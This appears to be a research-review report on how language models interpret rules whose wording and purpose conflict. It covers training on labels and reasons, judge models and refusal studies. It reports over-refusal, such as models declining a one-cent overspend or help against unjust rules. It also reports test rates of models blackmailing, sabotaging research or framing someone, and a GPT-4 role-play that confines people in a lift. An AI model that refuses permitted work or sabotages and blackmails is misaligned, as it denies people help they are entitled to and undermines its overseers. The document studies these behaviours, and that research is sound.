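Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, looked for such conflicts. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another, using a list of 3,307 values that earlier research had found in the answers of Claude models. In one request, an internet company asks whether it should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for fairer prices, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 put more weight on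 profit.

The researchers scored answers from twelve models, made by four companies, on a scale from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). At least two models differed meaningfully in more than 220,000 cases. In more than 70,000, the split was much wider, with some models favouring a value that others opposed.

Models from different companies have different specs, so some disagreement is expected. Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own published spec. In scenarios where the models' answers varied most, all five broke the spec 5 to 13 times as often as elsewhere. Many of these scenarios exposed direct contradictions in the spec. For example, it requires models to assume users have good intentions but also restricts dangerous information. A model asked for risky information with legitimate research uses breaks the first principle if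 it refuses and may break the second if it answers.

Even deciding whether an answer complied was difficult. Three models acting as judges reached a Fleiss's kappa of only 0.42, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If the judges would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.42 means they agreed about 71 per cent of the time. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted an answer that pushed back against a user's request, because under the spec the model should act like a conscientious employee. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the same answer because the user had only asked for a change to a text they had supplied, and the spec permits such changes.

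Zhang and colleagues wrote their requests to provoke conflict, so their figures don't measure how often conflicts arise in ordinary use. They also relied mostly on Claude models to score the answers, and they acknowledged that pretraining and other parts of development may explain some of the disagreement. Models can diverge on a new case just because their random seeds differ, so disagreement alone doesn't prove that a spec has a gap. The contradictions in the spec itself are stronger evidence, because anyone can check them by reading it.

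A park council would have the same trouble with a written purpose. It could explain in its documents that it wants peace and quiet and wants children to enjoy themselves, and a model could learn both aims perfectly without knowing whether to admit the electric toy car. The council can add a sentence explaining how to weigh the two aims if it has decided that. Otherwise, two models that have read the same document may choose differently.

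## Labels alone compared with labels and reasons

A council that can't say in advance how it weighs quiet against children's pleasure may still be able to explain each decision as it makes it. The developer could store these explanations with the labels, so that the gatekeeper trains on entries such as "violates, because it could hit someone" instead of just "violates".

### What a reason rules out

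A reason, taken literally, gives the verdict on every case it covers, whereas a bare label gives the verdict on only one. If the van must stay out because it could hit someone, then so must anything else that could hit someone, including things no one has yet tried to bring in.

The five yes-or-no features used earlier (vehicle, noise, danger, fumes and ground) show how much difference reasons make. The labels on the van and the walkers fit 57 simple rules, or about a billion if a rule may give any verdict on any combination of features. Suppose the developer adds the reason for the van's label, and the learner takes it to mean everything dangerous is banned. She then adds that the walkers may enter because they endanger nobody, and the learner takes this to mean everything harmless is allowed.

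| What the learner has | Simple rules that fit | Of these, ban the memorial | Unrestricted rules that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels | 57 | 25 | 1,073,741,824 |
| Two labels and the reason for the van's | 16 | 12 | 32,768 |
| Two labels and both reasons | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two clear cases are now enough to single out "ban dangerous things". This doesn't contradict the proof about clear cases, which concerned labels only.

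But people rarely mean their reasons so strictly. A park keeper who turns away a van because it could hit someone will still let an ambulance through. If the learner concludes only that danger is one of the features in the rule, 31 of the 57 rules remain, and 12 of them ban the memorial.

Reasons also add a risk, because a wrong reason attached to a correct label can eliminate the developer's own purpose, which a correct label alone never does. Suppose the council is worried about the old reservoir under the lawn, and the developer hires people who don't know about the reservoir to write the explanations. They label every van correctly but write that vans are dangerous. A learner that trusts this explanation will discard the council's real purpose and allow a truck weighing several tonnes onto the reservoir roof.

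### How the reason enters training

A language model trained on these entries has to predict the explanation as well as the verdict. If x is the case, y is the verdict and r₁, …, rₘ are the tokens of the reason, the error on one example is

−log P(y | x) − Σ log P(rₜ | x, y, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs from t = 1 to m. The first term is the error on the bare label, which can't separate a gatekeeper that responds to danger from one that responds to engines if their verdicts match. The second term can, because a network that represents danger should find "because it could hit someone" easier to predict.

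The formula doesn't require the verdict to depend on the reason, so a network could learn its verdicts from one feature and its explanations from another. A model that writes its reason first can base its verdict on that reason. When the verdict comes first, as in the formula, learning to explain can affect the verdict only by changing the network's weights.

An earlier reinforcement learning experiment showed that such a change can be large. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) put an agent in a simulated room with four objects and rewarded it for choosing the odd one out. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards fitted three rules. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture.

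Agents trained on rewards alone tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature for them to learn. Other agents also had to predict a short explanation that always named the same feature, such as shape. In the test, they chose by that feature more than 85 per cent of the time without receiving any explanations, although the rewards had favoured it no more than the other two features. In a related set of tasks, predicting explanations worked better than receiving them as input.

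This is close to the park problem, since the examples fit several patterns and only the explanations distinguish between those patterns. However, a program generated the explanations, each naming exactly one relevant feature. People explaining decisions at a park gate would be less consistent.

### A cent over the limit

In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) used reasons from real people. They recruited 303 participants in the United States and gave each ten short scenarios in which a case breaks a stated policy. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has said not to pay more than $10, and the cheapest flour costs more. Each scenario had six versions that broke the policy to different degrees. The flour, for example, cost between $10.01 and $25. Each participant saw one randomly chosen version of each scenario, answered yes or no, and explained their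 answer.

Most people were flexible about small breaches. At $10.01, 92.3 per cent would buy the flour. A pizza chain's policy limited deliveries to a ten-mile radius. Of those asked, 59.6 per cent would deliver a hundredth of a mile beyond the limit, but 90.6 per cent refused to go 15 miles beyond it. When a shop accepted returns only in original condition, 72.7 per cent would still take back a shirt that had arrived torn.

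Language models without further training refused almost everything. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and version, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

Asking the models for reasons did little to change this. When DiSorbo and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge by consequences, it refused to spend the extra cent because the friend might be upset. When they told it to judge by virtue, it refused on grounds of integrity. Making the smaller GPT-4o-mini reason in steps narrowed its average gap with human refusal rates only slightly, from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. The models produced these reasons themselves, so they gained no new information on what people care about.

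The researchers then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, each on people's responses to a single scenario. They trained some copies on the yes-or-no answers alone and others on each answer followed by the person's explanation, about 18 words in all. The table shows the average gap between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points.

| Model | Untuned | Answers only | Answers and explanations | Answers and explanations, tested on other scenarios |
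|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

Explanations helped GPT-4o a great deal, but Gemini did slightly better without them.

The GPT-4o comparison is uneven, with some copies of the model trained on 303 bare answers per scenario and others on only 50 explained answers. The researchers used fewer explained answers because OpenAI's platform had rejected many of the training sets and they hoped it would accept smaller ones. The copies trained on explained answers did better with a sixth as many examples, but those examples contained about 900 words in total, three times as many as the bare answers.

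Another difference is that the answers-only figure covers four scenarios, while the explanations figure covers the same four plus the flour. This can't account for the whole advantage of explanations. If the five scenarios count equally and the gap for flour was zero, the other four would still average 19.9 points, well below the answers-only gap of 29.3.

The comparison is fairer for Gemini, because both kinds of training used all 303 responses and all ten scenarios, and adding explanations didn't improve the results. One possible reason is that the verdict is only one of about 18 words, so most of the training error comes from the wording of the explanation. Training may therefore fit the network more to people's phrasing than to their decisions.

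The good result from labels alone is also consistent with the proof about clear cases, because the cases here were exceptions. Flour at $10.01 is a divergent case, since the friend's words forbid buying it but her likely purpose does not. A "yes" label on that case is evidence against the strict reading even without a reason attached. Clear cases would be flour at $6, which anyone would buy, and flour at $60, which hardly anyone would. Labels on those two cases fit both "never pay more than $10" and "never pay much more than $10". Reasons may therefore add more to a set of clear cases than they did here, but DiSorbo and colleagues did not test this.

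The last column of the table covers scenarios on which a copy had not trained, but only for copies trained with explanations. An explanation could well help with new scenarios because it can give a reason that applies to more than one case. One participant wrote of the torn shirt, "If it wasn't their fault, they shouldn't be held financially responsible." The idea of fault also applies to the scenario about a university applicant who fell ill on the day of a test, and a bare "yes" to the return doesn't mention it. DiSorbo and colleagues write that the Gemini copies trained on bare answers also transferred to new scenarios, but they give no figure for this in their results or appendix. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the explanations caused the transfer.

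Oddly, Gemini also came closer to people on unfamiliar scenarios than on those it had trained on. Averaging the results from several copies of the model may explain this. If one copy refuses 80 per cent of the time, another refuses 20 per cent and people refuse 50 per cent, each copy is 30 points off, but their average matches people exactly. The appendix describes combining the copies' refusal rates this way for a related check, and the transfer figures may have been calculated the same way.

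To check whether the tuned models had simply become more lenient, the researchers shuffled the six versions into every possible order and compared the models' refusal rates with people's. The true order gave a closer match than the shuffled ones, so the models were responding to how badly a case broke the policy.

A small gap doesn't mean that a model decides well. If 40 per cent of people would refuse the memorial entry, a model that refused it entry at random 40 per cent of the time would have a gap of zero.

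### Refusing the bait, with and without ethics

Kutasov and colleagues, whose training documents about Anthropic's constitution were discussed earlier, also experimented with examples of good conduct. They generated situations in which an AI system has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival system. They then collected responses from a Claude model and kept about 10,000 in which it did not take the unethical option. These examples were closer to clear cases than the flour was, because few people would dispute that the model acted rightly.

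Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on these responses reduced its misconduct rate in similar tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. In these tests, the model had chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime.

The team then generated new responses under extra instructions. The most effective instructions told the model to think about the role of AI systems in the world, admit uncertainty and oppose deception. The researchers removed the instructions before training and again kept only responses that refused the bait. These responses contained more discussion of ethics, and training on them reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent. Training on a set nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1 per cent.

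One explanation is that reasons help rule out other readings of the examples. A response in which the model ignores a chance to sabotage a rival and continues its work fits "act ethically", but it also fits "stick to the assigned task". If the response includes the reason that falsifying records is wrong, the second reading becomes less likely. Another of the team's findings fits this account: misconduct fell by more when they put an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved responses during training. Good conduct despite such an instruction counts against the reading "behave well unless told otherwise".

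However, the experiment doesn't compare responses that give reasons with responses that give none. In a sample response that the team generated without extra instructions, the model already declines sabotage because it "would compromise my integrity". The instructions could also have changed more than the reasoning. In a sample generated with them, the model plans to document the problem openly and take it to the proper channels, so it acts better as well as explaining itself better. In a shorter account of the work, Kutasov and colleagues attribute the improvement to deliberation about values and ethics. The results fit that explanation, but the model could also have improved by learning from better behaviour or more careful writing.

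Their next training set raises the same difficulty. It contained conversations in which a user, not the AI system, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice produced the same improvement as training on the larger set of bait situations, about 85 million tokens. To find out which steps in producing the advice mattered, the team left them out one at a time. The misconduct rate was 19 per cent without the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, but only 2 per cent without an earlier step that improved the users' questions.

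Answers to ethical dilemmas nearly always contain reasons, and the unrewritten answers presumably did too. If so, a model can train on many reasons and hardly improve. The rewritten answers may have had better reasons or better advice, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Training on the advice also improved the model on an automated assessment that covers many kinds of misbehaviour, while training on the bait situations, which were close to the test, did not. Anthropic had used the bait situations to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

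Anthropic developed the method, wrote the tests and trained the models, so outside confirmation would be valuable. Kutasov and colleagues themselves ask other laboratories to replicate the work.

Training may produce broad effects even without written reasons. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that directly rewarding beneficial traits improved behaviour across different subjects and under adversarial prompts. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on answers that followed a constitution made it safer, even in categories left out of the training. The study also compared constitutions written from different ethical perspectives, which could rank differently on familiar and unfamiliar cases. A developer who chose between two sets of reasons by how well they worked on clear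 cases might therefore choose the one that works less well on unfamiliar cases.

### Small models, boxes and spiders

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) report an independent test on much smaller models in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They fine-tuned a model with about 4 billion parameters on 150 maths problems whose final answers were boxed. They wanted the model to box every answer, including answers to questions about gifts and cooking. The examples fit both "box every answer" and "box maths answers", and after training on them the model boxed only 10.3 per cent of its answers outside maths.

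When every solution began with a sentence stating that the writer always boxes the final answer, the figure rose to 94.5 per cent. It stayed about as high when the researchers excluded the boxed answers from the training error. The trained model tends to write the sentence and then follow it. Similarly, a gatekeeper that had learned to begin with "I turn away anything that could hurt a visitor" might apply that sentence to the memorial.

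The sentence about boxes defines how widely the rule applies, which is enough to eliminate "box maths answers", but it gives no reason for wanting boxes.

As a control, De la Fuente and Conmy replaced the sentence with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", which has nothing to do with boxes. The model still boxed 62.5 per cent of its answers outside maths, so more than half of the gain appeared without any relevant content. Other irrelevant sentences gave between 21.5 and 44.5 per cent. The researchers can't explain this, but they suspect the "larger set" sentence encourages the model to treat any question as a formatted problem. DiSorbo and colleagues report no comparison with irrelevant text, so part of the benefit that GPT-4o got from explanations could have a similar source.

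A second experiment kept the recommendations and changed the reasons. GPT-4.1 wrote advice on questions that involved animals, such as whether to kill a harmless spider or move it outside. In one version, the reason given for moving the spider was that it might be able to suffer. In another, the reason was that killing it makes a mess. On 200 new prompts, models trained on the first version showed more concern for animals than models trained on the second.

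This comparison, which the Anthropic experiments lacked, keeps the recommended action the same while changing the reason. But the judge scored how much concern each answer expressed, and a model trained on sentences about suffering will write more of them. So the score doesn't measure whether the two models would give different advice when the kinder option was also the messier one.

Training on reasons that GPT-4.1 or one of Anthropic's models had rewritten also made the small models less accurate. Their scores on a set of difficult science questions fell from about 73 per cent to between 57 and 60 per cent. When a small model rewrote the reasons itself, its score fell less, to between 67 and 69 per cent, but it acquired the intended trait more weakly.

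The effect of reasoned examples can also fade with further training. De la Fuente and Conmy took the email-agent models that Li and colleagues had released and trained them further on harmless, unrelated examples. In a single run, the model that had learned from examples with written reasoning lost up to 88 per cent of its improvement, while the one that had first trained on documents about its spec lost up to 39 per cent.

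## How language models judge cases where wording and purpose part

Training on written reasons is meant to teach a model a rule's purpose so that it can apply that purpose to unlabelled cases. Researchers can also test language models that have already been trained and released. They can ask a model for a verdict on a case where a rule's wording and purpose conflict, ask it to help someone in such a case, or have it judge another system's conduct. These tests give quite different impressions of how well models use a purpose.

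### Four visitors to a restaurant

Experimental jurisprudence, the study of how people apply legal concepts, has a standard design for cases where a rule's wording and purpose diverge. Participants read a short story, called a vignette, that states a rule and its purpose. The experimenters vary separately whether someone's conduct breaks the wording and whether it defeats the purpose. Participants then say how much they agree that the person broke the rule.

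Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, applied this design to bans on dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. The restaurant bans dogs to stop pets from disturbing customers. The table shows the published vignettes and a new set the researchers wrote to match them. Its last column applies the same design to this report's running example, assuming that the park bans vehicles to protect visitors from injury.

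| Wording | Purpose | Published vignette | New vignette | At the park gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | Defeated | Man with an unruly dog | Woman with a noisy dog | Van driving over the lawn |
| Broken | Respected | Blind man with a guide dog | Disabled man with a service dog | Truck on a pedestal |
| Respected | Defeated | Man with a naughty monkey | Woman with a squawking parrot | People practising archery |
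| Respected | Respected | Colleagues meeting over dinner | Friends having lunch | Couple out walking |

People consider both wording and purpose, and wording usually counts for more. Nunes and colleagues report an earlier experiment by Flanagan and colleagues (2023), in which some people had to answer within 4 seconds and others had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Among those who waited, breaking the wording raised the share who thought the rule was broken by about 66 percentage points, and defeating the purpose raised it by about 24. Among those who had to answer quickly, the increases were about 48 and 39 points. One explanation is that people first react morally to a case, and a delay gives them time to suppress that reaction.

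### Stories written after the training cut-off

The published vignettes have been on the web for years, so a model could match people's answers because its training data included those vignettes. The new set tested for this. Nunes and colleagues recruited 115 people online, and each rated 16 vignettes, either all published or all new, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers put the same questions 240 times to each of four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2. They finished collecting answers in January 2025, and none of the models had training data from later than May 2024.

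Both wording and purpose affected every model's verdicts. On the published vignettes, violating a rule's wording raised a model's rating by 3.1 to 4.2 points, and defeating its purpose raised it by 1.7 to 2.6. On the new vignettes, whose answers the models could not have memorised, the ranges were 2.6 to 3.5 for wording and 2.4 to 3.2 for purpose. The models therefore gave purpose more weight on the new vignettes.

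People also gave the wording less weight in the new vignettes, 2.78 points compared with 3.08. This surprised the researchers, who had tried to make the two sets equivalent. They argue that the models picked up the same subtle difference between the sets as people did, which would be hard to do by rote. People's responses differed only slightly between the sets, though, by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

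Models can't have memorized answers to the new vignettes, but these closely resemble the old ones, with a service dog in place of a guide dog and a parrot in place of a monkey. Any model with a broad pretraining corpus has been trained on many discussions of assistance dogs in restaurants. A case like the memorial would need an exception without such precedent, and none of these vignettes includes one.

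A second experiment used four newer and smaller models, and varied the instructions at the start of the conversation and the direction of the rating scale. Wording and purpose still affected every model's verdicts under every variation. The models' average ratings also correlated well with people's (median 0.91, lowest 0.78).

Such a correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose people's agreement that a rule was broken rises by t when conduct breaks the wording and by p when it defeats the purpose, and that the two effects simply add. Across the four cases, the correlation between their answers and those of a judge who looks only at the wording is

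t / √(t² + p²)

With the figures for people who waited, 66 and 24, this comes to 0.94. A gatekeeper with no grasp of purpose could therefore agree very closely with people by this measure. The separate effect of purpose on the models' verdicts is much better evidence that the models use purpose.

Models that consider a rule's purpose can still differ greatly on cases where its wording and purpose diverge. In a third experiment, the researchers gave the first four models the earlier vignettes and reminded them either that they had only 4 seconds to answer or that they had to reflect for 15 seconds. The table shows how often two of these models said the rule was broken.

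| Model | Reminder | Only the wording broken | Only the purpose defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 seconds | 89% | 18% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 15 seconds | 98% | 24% |
| Gemini Pro | 4 seconds | 54% | 46% |
| Gemini Pro | 15 seconds | 70% | 49% |

If the dog ban is typical, Claude 3 Opus would exclude nearly every guide dog and admit most parrots. Gemini Pro was much closer to undecided about both.

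The reminder could not change how long a model spent on a question, because each answer was a single number. Nunes and colleagues reasoned that a model that had memorised the human results would copy the effect of hurrying, while one that had mastered the concept would ignore the reminder. GPT-4o and Llama ignored it, and the two models in the table partly copied people. In a fourth experiment, all four newer models reacted. Two shifted in the same direction as people, but in the other two the effect of the rule's purpose shifted the opposite way. This is hard to interpret, since a model that has to answer as a hurried participant might sensibly predict what such a person would say.

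The fifth and last experiment, which brought the number of models to 13, varied how much models reasoned before answering. For three of the five models tested, more reasoning made no detectable difference. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the wording somewhat less weight as its reasoning increased. The researchers also read a small sample of the written reasoning. Most of it relied on the wording, even in cases where only the purpose was defeated, and little of it mentioned the purpose. Yet purpose clearly affected these models' verdicts, so the written reasoning probably left out some of what produced those verdicts.

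### The story supplies the purpose

All these vignettes state the rule's purpose. The developer's gatekeeper, which trains on labelled vans and walkers, is not told the purpose. It would have to work out the purpose before applying it, and the experiments test only whether a model can apply a purpose it has been given.

For the dog ban, the labels on the unruly dog and the colleagues at dinner would be the same whether the owner was concerned about noise or about animal hair in the food, but the guide dog would be allowed in the first case and banned in the second. The results of Nunes and colleagues do not indicate that a model could tell from the labels which purpose the owner had.

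The models may not have relied on the sentence they were given. Most readers would guess that a restaurant bans dogs partly to avoid disturbance, so a model that ignored the sentence and used its general knowledge might give much the same verdicts. To tell which happened, an experimenter has to keep the rule and change its purpose.

Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) tested such cases with an invented rule in *When to Make Exceptions*. A summer camp bans "cannonballing", or jumping into the pool with as big a splash as possible. In some vignettes the ban is meant to protect children's art from the water, and in others to protect children in the art tent from the noise. One girl is so small that she makes a big splash but hardly any sound, so her jump defeats only the first purpose. When the ban was meant to protect the art, only 32 per cent of people thought she could jump.

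Language models of the time did badly on such cases. The researchers tested OpenAI's InstructGPT on 148 vignettes about the pool, queues and other people's property, and nearly all its errors came from sticking to the rule when most people would have made an exception. They also asked it separately about the harm an action would do, the benefit it would bring and whether it fitted the rule's purpose. It did worst on the question about purpose. Its F1 score there, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 36.6, lower than the 41.5 for random guessing.

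The model's explanations were no better. In 79 per cent of cases it justified its decision by quoting the literal rule and did not mention the new circumstances. It sometimes forbade cannonballing on a day with no art class.

Jin and colleagues then had the model consider the rule's function and what else was at stake before answering. Its overall F1 score rose from 53.9 to 64.5, but on the pool rule it rose only from 50.5 to 54.0, not far above chance. The newer models responded to purpose much more reliably, but on vignettes where the purpose was easy to guess. Repeating the pool experiment with them would better test whether they can use an unfamiliar purpose.

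### Asked for help instead of a verdict

A model might judge that a guide dog doesn't undermine the purpose of a ban on dogs and still refuse to help its owner bring it inside. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied this kind of behaviour in *Blind Refusal*. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule imposed by, for example, a government, an employer or a landlord. In about a sixth of the requests, the rule was sound and the user had no good excuse. The rest were meant to make it immediately clear to an impartial reader that the rule was unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or imposed without authority, or that the user's case justified an exception.

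The researchers sent these requests to 18 model configurations, meaning different models or the same model with different reasoning settings. The models refused somewhat less often when the rule did not deserve compliance (75.4 per cent of the time) than when it was sound (95.8 per cent). The 75.4 per cent includes replies that offered sympathy or legal alternatives but nothing the user could act on.

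Some of the caution also came from the subject matter, since more than half of the requests called for knowledge that someone could misuse elsewhere, such as how to bypass a lock or an alarm. The models refused 59.6 per cent of the defective-rule requests that did not call for such knowledge.

Individual models also differed widely. On requests that needed no dangerous knowledge, Gemini 3.1 Pro helped in 64 per cent of the cases with a defective rule or a good excuse, but in only 4 per cent of those with a sound rule. For the standard version of GPT-5.4, the figures were 21 and 3 per cent. Grok 4 helped in 83 per cent of the first group but also in 61 per cent of the second, so it was mostly just more willing to help anyone break a rule.

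Of the refusals, 56.5 per cent engaged in some way with what was wrong with the rule. In one case, a pregnant woman asked how to set food aside at communal meals where men eat first and women get only broth. GPT-5.4 acknowledged that the arrangement left the women short of protein, but it refused to explain how to take the food and suggested medical help and advocacy instead.

A reply could count as engaging without recognising the defect, because the judge, another copy of GPT-5.4, included replies that considered the user's complaint and then sided with the rule. When Pattison and colleagues checked a sample by hand, the judge had counted replies as engaging more often than human reviewers did. The true share of models that recognised the defect and refused anyway is therefore probably lower.

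Most of these cases also have little to do with a defeated purpose. A curfew imposed by a military junta may achieve exactly what the junta wants, and a housing association that overcharges its poorer members may be doing so deliberately. Of the 34 types of defect in the study, four come closest to the memorial truck:

- **Against the letter but not the spirit.** A park bans vehicles, and a parent wants to bring in a child's motorised wheelchair.
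- **Obsolete.** A housing association wrote its ban on satellite dishes for six-foot dishes and now applies it to one the size of a laptop.
- **Coordination lacking.** A city makes residents sort their recycling into five categories, but sends all of it to the same landfill.
- **Absurd or arbitrary.** An employer forbids red clothing for no reason at all, so the rule has no purpose to defeat.

Pattison and colleagues give refusal rates only for broad families of defects. The wheelchair case belongs to the family of justified exceptions, in which the models helped least, at 22.7 per cent. But that family contains 13 types, including the reverse of the wheelchair case, where someone follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. The study's example is a company that technically discloses its financial risks by burying them in footnotes. A model that judged by the purpose of disclosure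 might well refuse to help with that, and the refusal would count against it.

The researchers may have screened out some of the most obvious cases, because they rejected any request that a model could properly answer by saying that the rule already allowed the action. Many people would think that was the right answer for the child's wheelchair.

The satellite dish example had a different difficulty. The instructions for screening requests list it as a good case in one place, because the technology has changed, but reject it in another, because neighbours may dislike the look of any dish, however small. Whether the ban is obsolete depends on which purpose it had, and its wording fits both. Even people who set out to collect obvious examples of defeated purposes ran into a rule that fits more than one purpose.

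These results don't show that the models judge well and act badly. Rating a past act carries little risk, whereas explaining how to disable an alarm could have consequences the user hasn't mentioned. Also, neither study asked the same model for both a verdict and help on the same case. Still, a developer who wants a gatekeeper to open the gate for a wheelchair should test whether it does, because a good verdict on a questionnaire is weak evidence that it will. Language models' reluctance to overspend by a cent on flour is another reason to test.

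### Models that judge for other models

Developers often use a language model to judge whether another model has followed a rule. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a judge model compares two responses and picks the one that better follows a written principle. These choices become the training signal. If the principle were "no dogs", the labels for cases involving guide dogs would depend on whether the judge applied the principle to them.

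He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, investigated how language models read a rule when given no guidance on interpreting it. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models and had five open models judge whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. Each model judged first without guidance, then with instructions to read the rule narrowly, and then with instructions to read it broadly. Where the narrow and broad readings gave opposite verdicts, the researchers checked which one the unguided verdict matched.

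All five judges leaned towards broad readings on average, but this depended on the rule. Most read narrowly when the rule was to be ethical and avoid toxicity, or to avoid offending non-western cultural traditions. All five read broadly when the rule was about supporting life and liberty or reducing existential risks to humanity.

A rule's purpose can narrow the rule as well as broaden it, so interpreting by purpose can give a different result from reading broadly, although the researchers treat the two as counterparts. A broad reading of the dog ban might exclude both the parrot and the guide dog, whereas a reading based on the restaurant's purpose excludes the parrot but admits the guide dog. The judges' tendency to prefer broad readings is therefore not good evidence that they follow purposes.

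To show how far a broad reading can go, he and colleagues had GPT-4 play the operator of a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When told that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, GPT-4 shut the doors on a couple who wanted to go to the lobby. It eventually released them, on the grounds that keeping them might do more harm than good.

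The five judges often disagreed with each other too. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about recognising a right to equality and another about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85 per cent of conversations. Telling all the judges to use the same method of interpretation generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, though some methods worked better than others. But judges can agree and still be wrong, as they would be if all five read "no dogs" literally and turned away the guide dog.

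A judge model's verdict on a rule can also change when the model is given other rules alongside it. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six judge models on 500 scenarios with 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's model spec. The judges were given each rule alone and as part of the full set. Depending on the judge, verdicts showed a statistically significant difference for 65 to 79 per cent of the rules, and nearly all of these differences were towards leniency with the full set.

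In one scenario, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and an AI system replied that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 classified this reply as a violation when given only a rule against regulated advice, but found no major violations and passed it when given all the rules.

The researchers also measured how often a judge's overall verdict conflicted with its separate verdicts on single rules. They scored a violation as 1, an uncertain verdict as ½ and no violation as 0. If breaking any rule breaks the whole set, then

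overall verdict = highest of the separate verdicts

This failed in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of scenarios with two rules, and in 40 to 80 per cent with all 57. Some of this increase would occur even if context had no effect. If a judge wrongly reported a violation 1 per cent of the time, independently for each rule, the chance of at least one false report would be about 2 per cent with two rules (1 − 0.99²) and about 44 per cent with 57 (1 − 0.99⁵⁷). The rule-by-rule comparison is better evidence that context has an effect, because it doesn't accumulate errors in this way.

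Greater leniency can be justified. Fuller thought that a judge should read a rule together with the rules around it, and a restaurant's rule welcoming assistance animals gives a judge good reason to excuse the guide dog. The melatonin verdict looks more like an oversight, since the judge's reported answer did not appeal to any other rule. Many of the largest shifts were on matters of style, such as being warm or concise. But all six judges were also more lenient about a rule against the model pursuing goals it was not given, which a developer would probably want applied strictly.

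Making the judges go through every rule in turn reduced the inconsistency for three judges and increased it for two. Training can bring the overall and separate verdicts closer together, but Liao and colleagues point out that a developer could equally well train either to match the other. Someone therefore has to decide which reading of the rules is intended.

These habits matter most when a developer uses a judge model to label training cases. The judge will probably label the van and the walkers correctly however it reads the rule. Its reading affects its labels in cases where wording and purpose diverge, and if it consistently favours one over the other, its errors there will tend to go in the same direction. Even a small share of such errors could outweigh what a model has read about the rule, as in the crew-assignment experiment by Baines and colleagues. It is unclear how much damage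 a judge would do in practice, because neither study of judges trained another model on their verdicts.

The developer's choice of procedure would also affect the labels. Liao and colleagues note that training pipelines typically give the judge one rule at a time and combine the results. On their evidence, this produces stricter labels than giving it all the rules at once. If the developer later tested her gatekeeper with a judge that had all the rules at once, she would be applying a different standard from the one she used in training.

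She could use several judges and keep only the cases on which they all agree, but that would discard many divergent cases along with the doubtful labels. For the two most disputed rules, she would throw away more than 85 per cent of her data.

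## Using cases on which the purposes disagree: training, testing and deferring

A developer who keeps the cases that divide her judges can label some for training, hold others back for testing, or have the gatekeeper refer such cases to a person.

### What one more label does

Suppose a visitor brings a loud radio to the park. In the order used earlier (vehicle, noise, danger, fumes, ground), its features are 01000. A child's whistle has the same features, and most people would let both in because neither is a vehicle. But a council that banned vehicles to keep the park quiet may want to keep the radio out too.

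Fifty-seven simple rules fit the labels on the van and the walkers. The table shows how many still fit after one more label and, in brackets, how many of those ban the memorial truck.

| Case | Features | Rules left by "violates" | Rules left by "complies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud radio | 01000 | 16 (12) | 41 (13) |
| Parked ice-cream van with its engine running | 11011 | 41 (25) | 16 (0) |
| Memorial truck | 10001 | 25 (25) | 32 (0) |

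Labelling the radio either way eliminates at least 16 rules but doesn't settle whether the memorial is allowed. Labelling the ice-cream van can settle that without anyone mentioning memorials. If the van is allowed to stay, the 16 remaining rules ban only dangerous things, so they all allow the memorial, which is harmless.

### Near misses

The ice-cream van works well because it differs from the delivery van in only one feature. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), Patrick Winston called such cases near misses and described a learning program he had built around them. The program learned to recognise toy-block structures such as arches.

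The program starts with a description of one arch, in which two upright blocks support a third, and compares each new structure with that description. If a near miss lacks something in the description, for example because the third block is lying on the ground, the program marks the missing relation as required. If a near miss has something extra, such as uprights that touch, the program marks the extra feature as forbidden. If a genuine arch differs from the description, for example by having a wedge on top, the program loosens the description to include it.

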